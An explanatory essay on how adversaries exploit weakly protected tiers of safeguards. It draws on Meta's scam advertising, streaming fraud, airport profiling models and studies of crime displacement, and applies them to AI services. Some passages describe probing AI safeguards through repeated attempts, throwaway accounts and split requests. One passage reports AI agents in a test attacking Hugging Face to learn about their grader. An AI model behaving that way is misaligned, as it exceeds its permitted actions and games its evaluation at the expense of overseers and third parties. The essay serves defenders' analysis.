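# How adversaries exploit the weakest tier of safeguards tiered by salience

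## What it means to tier safeguards by salience

Companies that run online platforms and AI systems usually protect some of what passes through them much better than the rest. For example, since 2018 Meta has asked anyone who wants to place a political advertisement on Facebook or Instagram in the United States for a valid identity document and a confirmed American address. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), an investigation of internal company documents, reported that most other advertisers needed only a user account, which took an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth to open. Meta is now widening the checks, and Meta (2026) said in March that verified advertisers brought in 70% of its advertising revenue and that it wanted 90% by the end of the year. Measuring by revenue gives most weight to large advertisers. By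 number of advertisers, the verified share was 50% in November, according to a Meta policy director in Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), though that figure may cover only Türkiye and Azerbaijan.

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or marks misuse, such as an identity check, a filter, a watermark or human review. A tier is a class of outputs, users or access routes that receives the same strength of safeguard. An output is anything a system produces or carries, such as a post, an advertisement, a generated picture or a model's answer. Political advertisers formed one tier on Facebook. Nearly everyone else belonged to the bulk, the large remainder outside the tier that attracts attention. The floor is the strength of the weakest safeguard that every output or account must pass. Facebook's floor for proof of identity was the sign-up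 form.

Salience is how likely the public, the press, regulators or the operator's own leadership are to notice an output. An operator tiers safeguards by salience when it puts stronger safeguards on the outputs these groups are more likely to notice. Political advertisements became salient after the 2016 American election, during which Russian advertisers posed as American activists and some paid in roubles.

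Meta's staff came close to tiering safeguards purely by salience in Japan. They knew that Japanese regulators judged the company by searching its public library of advertisements. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In documents that Reuters obtained, they described this as managing "prevalence perception". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that an advertisement deleted in this way also disappears from the platforms. Reuters' account agrees, so the searches were a real safeguard, but they covered only the advertisements that a regulator was likely to see.

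### Salience, severity and attacker value

Severity is how much harm an output does if someone misuses it, whether or not anyone notices. Attacker value is what an adversary gains by succeeding in a given tier. Both often rise and fall with salience, so people can easily mistake the three for a single quantity called "risk".

In March 2023, an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat spread worldwide, and many people mistook it for a photograph. Although the image was highly visible, it is hard to name anyone it hurt.

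Help with laboratory work in a private chat is the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used such models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible protocol is still a long way from a weapon, and most people who ask such questions have honest reasons. But someone without them could do enormous harm, and no journalist would come across the conversation.

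Some outputs are worth almost nothing individually. Streaming services such as Spotify pay a small royalty each time someone plays a song, and Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, had automated accounts play songs that he owned. In an October 2017 email, which prosecutors cite in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith calculated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, he would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. A billion plays of one song would have raised suspicion, so Smith acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and spread the plays across them so that no song stood out. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and received 18 months in prison that October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced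 To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment had put his takings above $10 million, but Compton (2026) reports a later figure of more than $8 million in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*.

Scam advertising follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The British consumer organisation Which? cites Meta documents from late 2024 estimating that advertisements with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought Meta about $7 billion a year. On those figures, scammers pay roughly an eighth of a cent per showing and presumably expect to make more than that back.

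### Why operators tier at all

Operators tier safeguards because they lack the money and review time to apply the strongest one to everything, and because doing so would burden honest users. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Reviewing even 100 billion of them in that time, at ten seconds each, would take more than half a million full-time reviewers, so software decides most cases. To choose what people should look at first, Meta weighs severity, the likelihood that an item breaks the rules, and virality, meaning how quickly users are sharing it. Virality is closely related to salience, but Meta considers it alongside severity, and few real tiers rest on salience alone.

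Cost is another reason to tier safeguards. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could cost up to another 4.8% of revenue, according to the documents that Reuters saw. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that second cost would be at most nearly $8 billion, about four times the cost of the checks. For an AI developer, much of the cost is computing. Running a second model on every exchange adds to that cost, so developers have a reason to reserve it for cases where they expect trouble. One way to do this is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computing covers every exchange and a check that needs more covers only the exchanges that the first one flags.

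Strong safeguards also penalize people who have done nothing wrong. About one in ten of Meta's removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. An operator can reduce these mistakes by acting only when it is nearly sure. For example, Meta's advertising systems blocked an advertisement only at 95% certainty of fraud, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents. A threshold that high spares nearly every honest business but lets through an advertisement that is 80% likely to be a scam.

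The same worry about mistakes shaped a change that Meta announced in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* explains that the company would keep searching proactively for illegal and high-severity violations but rely more on reports to find less severe ones. Severity determines what belongs in the upper tier, but action in the lower tier depends more on someone noticing the violation, and therefore on its salience.

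Legal duties can also create tiers. Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify all advertisers and most countries do not, so a company that does only the legal minimum ends up with safeguards that vary by country. The European Union's Digital Services Act is broader, since it requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Act by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. It gave advertiser verification as one example of a remedy, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta rejects the findings. Stone replied that the company took down more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them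 before anyone reported them, according to Markovic's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, so it does not measure how many Meta missed.

Of the reasons for tiering safeguards, concern for reputation leads most directly to tiering by salience, because failures damage a company's reputation when people hear about them. After a London conference on fraud in March 2025, Meta staff wrote with satisfaction that speakers had "rarely called out" the company, which had been shamed repeatedly at earlier events.

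Operators defend tiering openly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported Meta's explanation for setting a verification target of 90% rather than 100%. Meta said that verification works best within a "multi-layered, risk-based approach", and that the unverified remainder would be low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Verifying such shops does waste everyone's time, but the argument holds only as long as fraudsters cannot pass as low-risk businesses.

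### Salience as a stand-in for harm

Harm is hard to measure and attention is easy to measure, so there is a respectable case for letting one stand in for the other. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, gave the formula that Facebook used when he was its head of analytics:

total impact = views of violating content × impact per view

Impact per view is harder to measure than the number of views, and Schultz conceded that the company could not put hate speech, graphic violence and terrorist propaganda on one numerical scale. But if impact per view is roughly constant within a category, ranking that category's posts by views also ranks them by harm. A reviewer who has time for only one of those posts then does the most good by reviewing the one that is about to get the most views.

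Public failures may also do harm that view counts don't measure. A forged video of a candidate just before an election can make people doubt genuine footage afterwards. An operator that loses its users' trust will also get fewer of the user reports that its moderation partly depends on. On this view, guarding the visible outputs first is a sensible use of limited effort.

View counts fail as a stand-in for impact when impact per view varies more than views do. Schultz gives the example of a naked picture, which breaks Facebook's rules whoever posts it. The damage is far greater when a man posts it to take revenge on a former partner, even if only a few dozen people who know her ever see it. A dangerous laboratory protocol can also cause harm even if only one person reads it.

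Harm that an adversary spreads over many items also escapes. If *n* items each get *v* views, and each view does harm *h*, the total harm is *n* × *v* × *h*. A system that ranks items one at a time by their views responds only to *v*. Smith kept *v* tiny and made *n* enormous. There are signs of similar blind spots in moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that one new AI system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any existing review team had caught.

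Reach also differs from salience, a distinction missing from the argument based on Schultz's formula. The European Commission found that scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, so by the formula they should have ranked near the top. But an advertising system shows each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, and few of those people are regulators or reporters. Something can therefore reach a very large number of people without being noticed by anyone who could embarrass the operator.

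### Strong and weak tiers in four areas

The same pattern appears in four areas, and describing them requires a few technical terms. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers. A watermark is a pattern, usually hidden, that a generator builds into a picture, sound or text so that a detector can recognise it later. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes such as harmful and harmless, usually by giving each a score. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

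| Area | Typical strong tier | Typical weak tier |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance (marking where content came from) | A visible label beside the content, often with a watermark | A label inside a menu, file data that a copy can lose, or no mark |
| Content moderation | Identity checks, active searching, human review | Automated screening with a high threshold; action after a user's report |
| Monitoring of model outputs | Extra classifiers for the gravest subjects, such as biological weapons | The refusals that the developer trained into the model |
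| Detection of API abuse | Identity checks and human investigation for large or sensitive accounts | Sign-up with an email address and a payment card; automatic limits on use |

The difference within a row can look small. Under what it calls a risk-based framework, Meta puts an "AI Info" label on videos that advertisers make with its generative tools, either next to the word "Sponsored" or inside a three-dot menu. A viewer sees the label next to "Sponsored" without doing anything but has to open the menu to find the other.

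The word "salience" fits the monitoring of model outputs least well, because the reason for guarding so heavily against biological misuse is surely its severity. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get past a model's safeguards on other subjects, so a tier can be weak even when there is a good reason for making another strong.

### Three claims to keep apart

"Adversaries exploit the weakest tier" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

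Tiering safeguards by salience can mean that a weak tier exists. Anyone can establish this by reading the defender's rules or by signing up. Facebook's sign-up form was enough to show that most advertisers faced looser requirements than political ones, but it didn't show whether anyone exploited the difference.

Exploiting the weakest tier can mean simply using it, and measuring that requires counting the abuse inside it. According to Reuters, Meta's staff did this in 2022 and found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. The last category mixes shoddy goods with fraud, so the figure overstates the crime, but it is still evidence of heavy use. However, the scammers among those advertisers may have been in the weak tier from the start and may never have been interested in political advertising.

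The hardest claim to prove is that adversaries moved to the weak tier because the operator strengthened another one. Proving it requires figures from before and after the change, something to compare them with, and a way to rule out a general rise in abuse. Even good figures can mislead about whether adversaries chose to move. When Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta's staff saw fraudulent advertisements fall there and run more often in other countries, but Meta's own delivery system had rerouted them without the advertisers having to decide anything.

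Smith's emails contain direct evidence of motive, which is rare. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told two associates in December 2018 that they needed a great many songs quickly to "work around the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now". He was changing his method because a safeguard had improved. But he is only one adversary, and we can't learn from his emails how many other fraudsters met the same policies and gave up.

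## The conditions under which a weak tier can be exploited

A weak tier gives an adversary an opening only when four premises hold:

1. The adversary can learn which tier it is in.
2. It can choose its tier or change it.
3. It can reach its goal from the lower tier.
4. Its chance of success there exceeds its deterrence threshold, the lowest chance at which it will still make the attempt.

Scam advertisers on Facebook met all four conditions. They could read in Meta's rules who faced an identity check, and they avoided it by not advertising about politics. Fake investment offers don't need political content to make money. Because Meta blocked only near-certain fraud, the advertisers had a good chance of success. In other settings, at least one condition fails, and the weak tier may then do little harm.

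### Cases where a premise fails

American car thieves couldn't tell cars with Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car, from the weaker tier of cars without it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that Lojack's arrival coincided with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, which also benefited owners who had never bought the device. Theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Lojack may not account for the whole fall, because other things changed in those cities too. In Mexico the public knew which Ford models carried the device, and Gonzalez-Navarro, in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that Lojack harmed other owners when thieves could tell which cars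 had it.

An AI developer can hide its tiers in a similar way, for example by running an extra classifier on some conversations without announcing it. It could also mislead adversaries about where its system is weak. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a defender who does this. The attacker concentrates on a point that only looks weak, and its gain disappears as the defender's capacity grows. This is a theorem about an idealised game, and the deception would be harder to keep up against real users.

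An adversary who knows where the light checks are may still be unable to reach them. Trusted traveller programmes, such as PreCheck at American airports, give people less screening if they first pass a background check. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, modelled 100 attackers facing such a programme. Uniform screening that catches 80% of attackers lets 20 through. In one scenario, half the public applies to the programme and the airport spends all the effort it saves on screening everyone else. If no attackers apply, only 8.9 get through. If all of them apply and the background check rejects 70%, 19.6 get through, almost as many as under uniform screening. If the check rejects 90%, the number falls to 13.3.

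These figures assume that the airport reduces screening in the trusted lane by exactly the right amount, and that attackers keep coming to the checkpoint however bad their odds become. In the 19.6 case, too large a reduction would let more attackers through than uniform screening does. Still, the model shows that the results depend heavily on attackers' access to the weak tier.

The lower tier may also lack what the adversary wants. Someone who needs instructions for recovering a virus gains nothing from a model's weaker safeguards on other subjects. Michael Smith could profit from the lower tier with his AI-generated songs because obscure songs earned royalties too.

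An adversary can often reach its goal from the lower tier, but doing so has a drawback. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models attackers who choose which demographic group to recruit from and defenders who choose which groups to search. Members of some groups are more reliable, meaning more likely to carry out the attack once they are past the checkpoint. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, defenders search the reliable groups more often, and attackers tend to send people from the less reliable groups, who are searched less but fail more often once past the checkpoint.

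Splitting a task into parts can make a weak tier easier to exploit, because the parts may pass through weaker safeguards even if the whole task would trigger the strongest ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which the attacker broke its intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible.

Finally, a tier may be weak only by comparison and still be strong enough to stop an attack. The Israeli airline El Al questions every passenger and checks every carry-on bag. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) reported that the airline had gone more than thirty years without a terrorist incident despite daily threats. In 1986, as Jackson and colleagues recount, Nezar Hindawi hid a bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. She would not have fitted a terrorist profile, but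 El Al's guards found the bomb before she boarded.

### The Carnival Booth argument

American airports handled about 639 million passengers a year and could not search everyone as closely as El Al did. In 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration deployed Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS) to decide whom to search. CAPS scored each passenger's data against a secret profile of a terrorist and flagged the highest scorers on each flight, plus a few people at random. Staff might search a flagged passenger's bags or body, or ask extra questions. Everyone else went through only the basic screening.

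Chakrabarti and Strauss, then students at MIT, pointed out that passengers could tell when the system had flagged them. A terrorist cell could therefore find out which of its members the profile missed without knowing anything about the profile. The cell sends a member on an ordinary flight with no weapon. If staff single him out, it sends somebody else. It continues until it finds a member whom the system consistently fails to flag, then gives him the real mission. Chakrabarti and Strauss named the method Carnival Booth, after the fairground invitation to "step right up and see if you're a winner."

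In their example, an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them at random, every attacker faces an 8% risk of a thorough search, whatever the cell does. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a cell member the profile has already passed over faces only a 2% risk.

The effect on arrests is much smaller than the fall from 8% to 2% suggests. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and that basic screening does so 25% of the time:

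- Random selection catches 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29% of attackers.
- Profiling catches 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26% of attackers whom the profile never flags.

The difference is three percentage points, though the paper gives it as four. If an attacker makes no trial runs and the profile flags him 60% of the time, his chance of arrest on the same assumptions is 56%, far higher than if he had made trial runs or faced random searches. So the main damage from Carnival Booth is the loss of a large benefit the operator was counting on. The operator also ends up slightly worse off than with random searches.

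No cell can make endless trial runs, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated attacks to see how many it would need. They ran 7,000 attacks for each number of trial runs, under several guesses about how terrorists and ordinary travellers score. After four unflagged runs, the profile did worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. More accurate profiles made little difference, though the simulated cell could keep recruiting until somebody passed.

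Some evidence suggests that real terrorists thought along these lines. Newsweek reported that Mohammed Atta and his fellow hijackers had taken their target flights in the weeks before 11 September 2001. But the hijackers hardly needed to avoid the strong tier. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) reports that CAPS flagged six of the 19 and that staff selected three more because of problems with their documents. All nine boarded anyway. Staff carrying out the thorough search at the time didn't look for the box cutters the hijackers used.

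Chakrabarti and Strauss wanted the government either to scrap the profile or to hide the flag from passengers. Hiding it is easy with checked luggage, since staff can send some bags to a slower, better scanner out of sight. They also noted that a cell can't safely test a bag search, because it can only learn whether staff would find a bomb by bringing one. Their main recommendation was to improve basic screening. Raising its success rate from 25% to 40% would lift arrests under random selection from 29% to 42.8%, a much larger gain than the three-point difference between profiling and random selection.

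### Attackers who give up

Martonosi and Barnett replied that trial runs can also discourage an attacker. They describe the system with five quantities:

- *C* is the chance that the profile classes an actual attacker as high risk.
- *r* is the share of low-risk passengers whom staff pick at random for a thorough search.
- *p*₁ is the chance that basic screening stops an armed attacker.
- *p*₂ is the chance that the thorough search stops one. It includes the basic screening, so *p*₂ is at least as large as *p*₁.
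- *T* is the attacker's deterrence threshold.

An attacker who goes ahead then succeeds with probability

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(1 − *p*₂)

The first term covers an attacker who is not selected, either by the profile or at random, and then gets past basic screening. The second covers an attacker who is selected in either way and gets past the thorough search.

In their example, *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.85, *C* is 0.60, *r* is 0 and *T* is 0.25. The single attacker knows these numbers. Without a trial run, his chance of success is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 41%. That is above his threshold, so he attacks.

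If an attacker makes a trial run, there is a 60% chance that staff single him out. He then knows that he would face the thorough search, which he has only a 15% chance of getting past, and he gives up. There is a 40% chance that nobody stops him, in which case he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. This is nine points (0.60 × 0.15) lower than without the trial run, because learning his odds deters him from some attacks that would have succeeded.

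This result depends heavily on the threshold. Keeping the other numbers the same and changing only *T* gives the following chances of a successful attack:

| Deterrence threshold | Without a trial run | With a trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who requires at least a 50% chance of success would not attack if he couldn't probe, because his chance would be only 41%. A trial run gives him a 40% chance of discovering that his chance of success is really 80%. Later in the paper, Martonosi and Barnett treat this threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. Applying that range to this example gives an average chance of a successful attack of 13% without trial runs and 32% with them. Probing can deter an attack, as they say, but under their own assumption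 about terrorists' thresholds it would help the attacker here.

The number of attackers also matters. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a cell has arbitrarily many members and that the system classifies each one independently, so someone eventually passes. Martonosi and Barnett doubted both assumptions, because real cells may be small and an intelligence service that knows its suspects are connected may flag them together.

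The benefit of adding members depends on how independently the system classifies them. In their example, if the system classifies two members independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.60² = 64%. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.64 × 0.80 = 51%, compared with 41% without trial runs. With five members it is 74%. If the system always classifies the members alike, the chance of success stays at 32% however many there are.

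Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, which is true if the profile is better. If *C* is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.20, a pair of independently classified attackers succeeds 21.5% of the time without trial runs and 15% of the time with them.

### The value of a higher floor

The same model can be used to compare improvements. Let *s* be the chance that an attacker faces the thorough search, so that *s* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*r*. The chance that security stops an attacker who makes the attempt, which Martonosi and Barnett call *Q*, is then

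*Q* = (1 − *s*)*p*₁ + *s* × *p*₂ = *p*₁ + *s*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

When *r* is small, *s* is close to *C*, and this becomes

*Q* ≈ *p*₁ + *C*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is the floor, which every attacker has to get past. The extra protection, *p*₂ − *p*₁, applies only to attackers whom the profile flags. If basic screening improves by one percentage point, and the thorough search, which includes it, improves by the same amount, *Q* rises by a full point. Adding a point to *C* raises *Q* by only *p*₂ − *p*₁ of a point, and adding a point to the extra protection raises it by only *C* of a point. Both are less than one, so adding a point to the floor raises *Q* the most.

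Martonosi and Barnett guessed that realistic values were 0.50 for *C*, 0.20 for *p*₁ and 0.50 for *p*₂, which make *Q* 35%. Raising the floor, *p*₁, by five points while keeping the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂ the same would bring *Q* to 40%. Better targeting would have to raise *C* by almost 17 points to achieve the same gain.

Better screening also deters some attackers, so raising *Q* by five percentage points can lower the chance of a successful attack by ten. This example assumes that the lowest chance of success attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. When *Q* is 35%, an attacker has a 65% chance of success and 80% of attackers would accept those odds, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. When *Q* is 40%, only 70% of attackers would go ahead, and the chance falls to 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%.

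The advantage of raising the floor depends on the thorough search improving too. If *p*₂ stays the same, raising the floor by a point is worth only 1 − *C*, because it does nothing about attackers who face the thorough search. In the earlier example, where *C* is 0.60, that is 0.40 of a point, less than the 0.65 gained from a point of better targeting. Costs matter too, and Martonosi and Barnett accept that some of these improvements may be easier to achieve than others.

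Targeting loses its value once the adversary can choose its tier. A cell that has found a member whom the profile always misses has reduced *C* to 0, which leaves

*Q* = *p*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

With *p*₁ at 0.20, *p*₂ at 0.85 and *r* at 0.10, security stops this attacker 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 26.5% of the time. An operator who still believed *C* was 0.60 would expect about 62%. Making the thorough search perfect would raise the true figure only to 28%. Raising basic screening from 20% to 30% instead would raise it to 35.5%.

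Operators may still have reason to treat people differently. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) studied a design in which staff search every flagged passenger by hand and send the rest through a screening machine. It found that this design could be worse than no profiling if the machine was good enough. Giving each group its own machine, set for that group, worked better.

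In *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013) then allowed attackers to game the profile. The best version of profiling still did at least as well as no profiling. But an operator gets that result only if it accounts for gaming when it sets its tiers, and an operator that still believes *C* is 0.60 hasn't accounted for it.

### How AI services differ from airports

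Someone caught misusing an AI service can usually try again, unlike a terrorist caught with a bomb at an airport. This lowers the deterrence threshold, which is the chance of success above which an attempt is worth making. Suppose that success is worth *V* to the adversary, failure means a loss of *F*, and the attempt itself takes almost no money or effort. The threshold is then *F* / (*V* + *F*). If failure means prison, *F* is enormous and the threshold is high. If failure means replacing an account for 30 cents and success is worth $100, the threshold is about 0.3%.

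The University of Cambridge runs an index of the cost of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. The phone numbers that fraudsters use for verification typically sell for less than 30 US cents each, The Jerusalem Post reported, and *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a lowest price of 8 cents. Paid access to a model usually also requires a payment card, which adds to the cost. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes a similar trade-off, in which an attacker stays away only if searching for a weakness would cost more than it expects to gain.

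An adversary who can easily make many attempts may also succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. With a 1% chance per attempt, an adversary has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because a safeguard that stops one attempt tends to stop similar ones. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people emailed a copy of the AI assistant OpenClaw to make it reveal a secret. None of 6,000 attempts worked. If the attempts were comparable and independent, each probably had less than a one in 2,000 chance of success. Being able to try repeatedly is little help against a safeguard that fails so rarely, though a skilled attacker with a new technique might have done better.

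Chakrabarti and Strauss could assume that adversaries would not probe bag searches, since a failed test would end in arrest. A failed attempt on an AI model normally ends in a refusal, or at worst in the loss of the account. The adversary also learns something about the safeguard from the refusal, so every real attempt doubles as a trial run. Someone who can keep opening new accounts is much closer to the unlimited cell that Martonosi and Barnett found implausible. People who abuse online services are sometimes prosecuted, but Smith was sentenced to prison nine years after the email in which he worked out his earnings.

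Adversaries may also misjudge their chances, although Martonosi and Barnett assume they estimate them accurately. In July 2026, 684 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, explains that the agents already had a way to produce correct answers to their tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them, and most joined the attack to find out more about it. The grader did not check this, so they gained nothing from the attack. An operator therefore can't assume that uncertainty about its safeguards will deter adversaries.

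Operators of AI services have some advantages over airports. They can record every failed attempt and change a safeguard overnight, whereas the CAPS profile probably stayed the same for long periods. But they can connect one attempt with the next only if they know that both came from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* therefore suggests making throwaway identities harder to obtain, for example through stronger checks on identity or payment. Such checks would make each failure a bigger setback for the adversary and leave it with fewer accounts to probe with.

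## Displacement: what counts as evidence that attackers moved

Displacement occurs when adversaries switch to another target, method, place or tool because the first one became better protected. Criminologists and economists have looked for it in burglary, car theft and terrorism for decades, and operators can apply the same research methods to accounts and outputs.

### Kinds of displacement

Suppose a homeowner fits a strong new lock to the back door. A burglar who had planned to come in that way has several options:

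- **Target:** he breaks into the house next door, which has an old lock.
- **Place:** he goes to another part of town.
- **Method:** he climbs through a window instead.
- **Tool:** he buys something that opens the new lock.

He could also wait for a better time, or turn to another crime such as shoplifting. Criminologists count a change of offender as displacement too. If the police arrest a drug dealer whose customers still want drugs, another dealer may take over and leave the neighbourhood with as much dealing as before, even though nobody has moved.

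Displacement doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a safeguard. In a 2004 study of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield found that burglars broke in from the front more often afterward, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

### Three things that look like displacement

An operator that strengthens one tier and then examines another for the first time will probably find some abuse there, but that abuse may have been present from the start. A single count, such as the one Meta's staff made of new advertisers in 2022, therefore can't show that attackers moved.

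The operator may also have become better at finding abuse in the weak tier. Suppose the tier contains 1,000 abusive accounts and staff find 20% of them. If a new classifier raises that share to 40%, the recorded number doubles from 200 to 400, even though no adversary has changed its behavior.

Finally, the operator's own system may redirect the abuse, as Meta's advertising system did after Taiwan made verification compulsory. The new victims suffer just as much, but the remedy differs because an operator can correct its own delivery system, while an adversary who has moved deliberately may move again.

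### A study design that separates them

To tell displacement from these lookalikes, an operator needs a dated change in one tier, counts of abuse before and after it in both tiers, and a comparison group that the change didn't affect. The comparison group shows how much abuse would have risen or fallen anyway. Here is an invented example:

| | Cases before | Cases after | Expected without the change |
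|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened tier | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Weak tier | 500 | 800 | 600 |
| Comparison group | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Abuse in the comparison group rose by 20%, so the other two tiers would presumably have seen a 20% rise as well. The safeguard therefore prevented 800 cases in the strengthened tier, and 200 extra cases appeared in the weak one. The displaced share is

(800 − 600) / (1,200 − 400) = 25%

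Without the comparison group, the operator would have seen a fall of 600 and a rise of 300, and concluded that half the abuse had moved.

Counts from before the change show how much abuse was already in the weak tier. To rule out better detection as the cause of an increase, the operator has to measure abuse the same way throughout, for example by having reviewers check a random sample from each tier every month against a fixed standard.

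Redirection by the system is harder to rule out because it changes the counts in the same way displacement does. To tell the two apart, the operator needs a record of what adversaries chose, such as the countries a scammer selected for an advertisement, as well as where the advertisement appeared.

The comparison group must also be one that adversaries are unlikely to move to. If they do move there, abuse in that group rises, and the safeguard seems to have prevented more abuse than it did.

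### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. This finding does not show what would-be hijackers did instead.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines whether attackers switched from one type of attack to another after a policy began, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks by type from 1968 to 1988. It assesses six policies with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, and estimates how much each series changed when a policy began. If hijackings fall and kidnappings rise at that date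 by more than past attacks would predict, both changes count as effects of the policy.

They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased.

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) compares hijackings with all other hostage-taking. In the three years after January 1973, hijackings fell steeply while other hostage-taking rose sharply. Both can bring ransom money, prisoner releases and wide media coverage, so one is a plausible substitute for the other. Kidnappings in the 1970s also caused more casualties than hijackings, so counting incidents may understate the harm from displacement.

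Terrorists also seem to have changed where they attacked and what weapons they used. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds fell and attacks on American diplomats elsewhere rose. Hijackers eventually got around metal detectors by using plastic guns or threatening to ignite bottles of liquid they said was flammable. Many of those who used the bottles wanted asylum in Cuba, so they may not have been the kind of people the detectors stopped in 1973.

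This evidence includes a dated change and counts of several types of attack before and after it. It lacks a good comparison group because airports in many places installed detectors at about the same time, so anything else that increased kidnappings in 1973 could look like displacement. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism research, reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings but "may" shift terrorists to other attacks, and that the field had almost no high-quality evaluations.

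### Hidden and advertised car trackers

The evidence on Lojack is stronger because the device reached different places at different times. It arrived in Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, according to the NBER summary. Ayres and Levitt could therefore check whether theft fell in each market when Lojack arrived there.

There was no sign that thieves were moving away from the protected cities. Car theft in the rest of each state also fell, though by less. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them.

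In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack free of charge in certain new models and only in certain states, starting with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001 and eventually covering nine models in four states. Ford's distributors used the local media to publicise each model's inclusion.

Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 for the published version of his study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013). The insurers recorded thefts consistently and had no incentive to distort them, which makes better detection an unlikely explanation for any change. He estimated the following effects:

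| Cars | Thefts per year before | Estimated change per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, Lojack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Lojack models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
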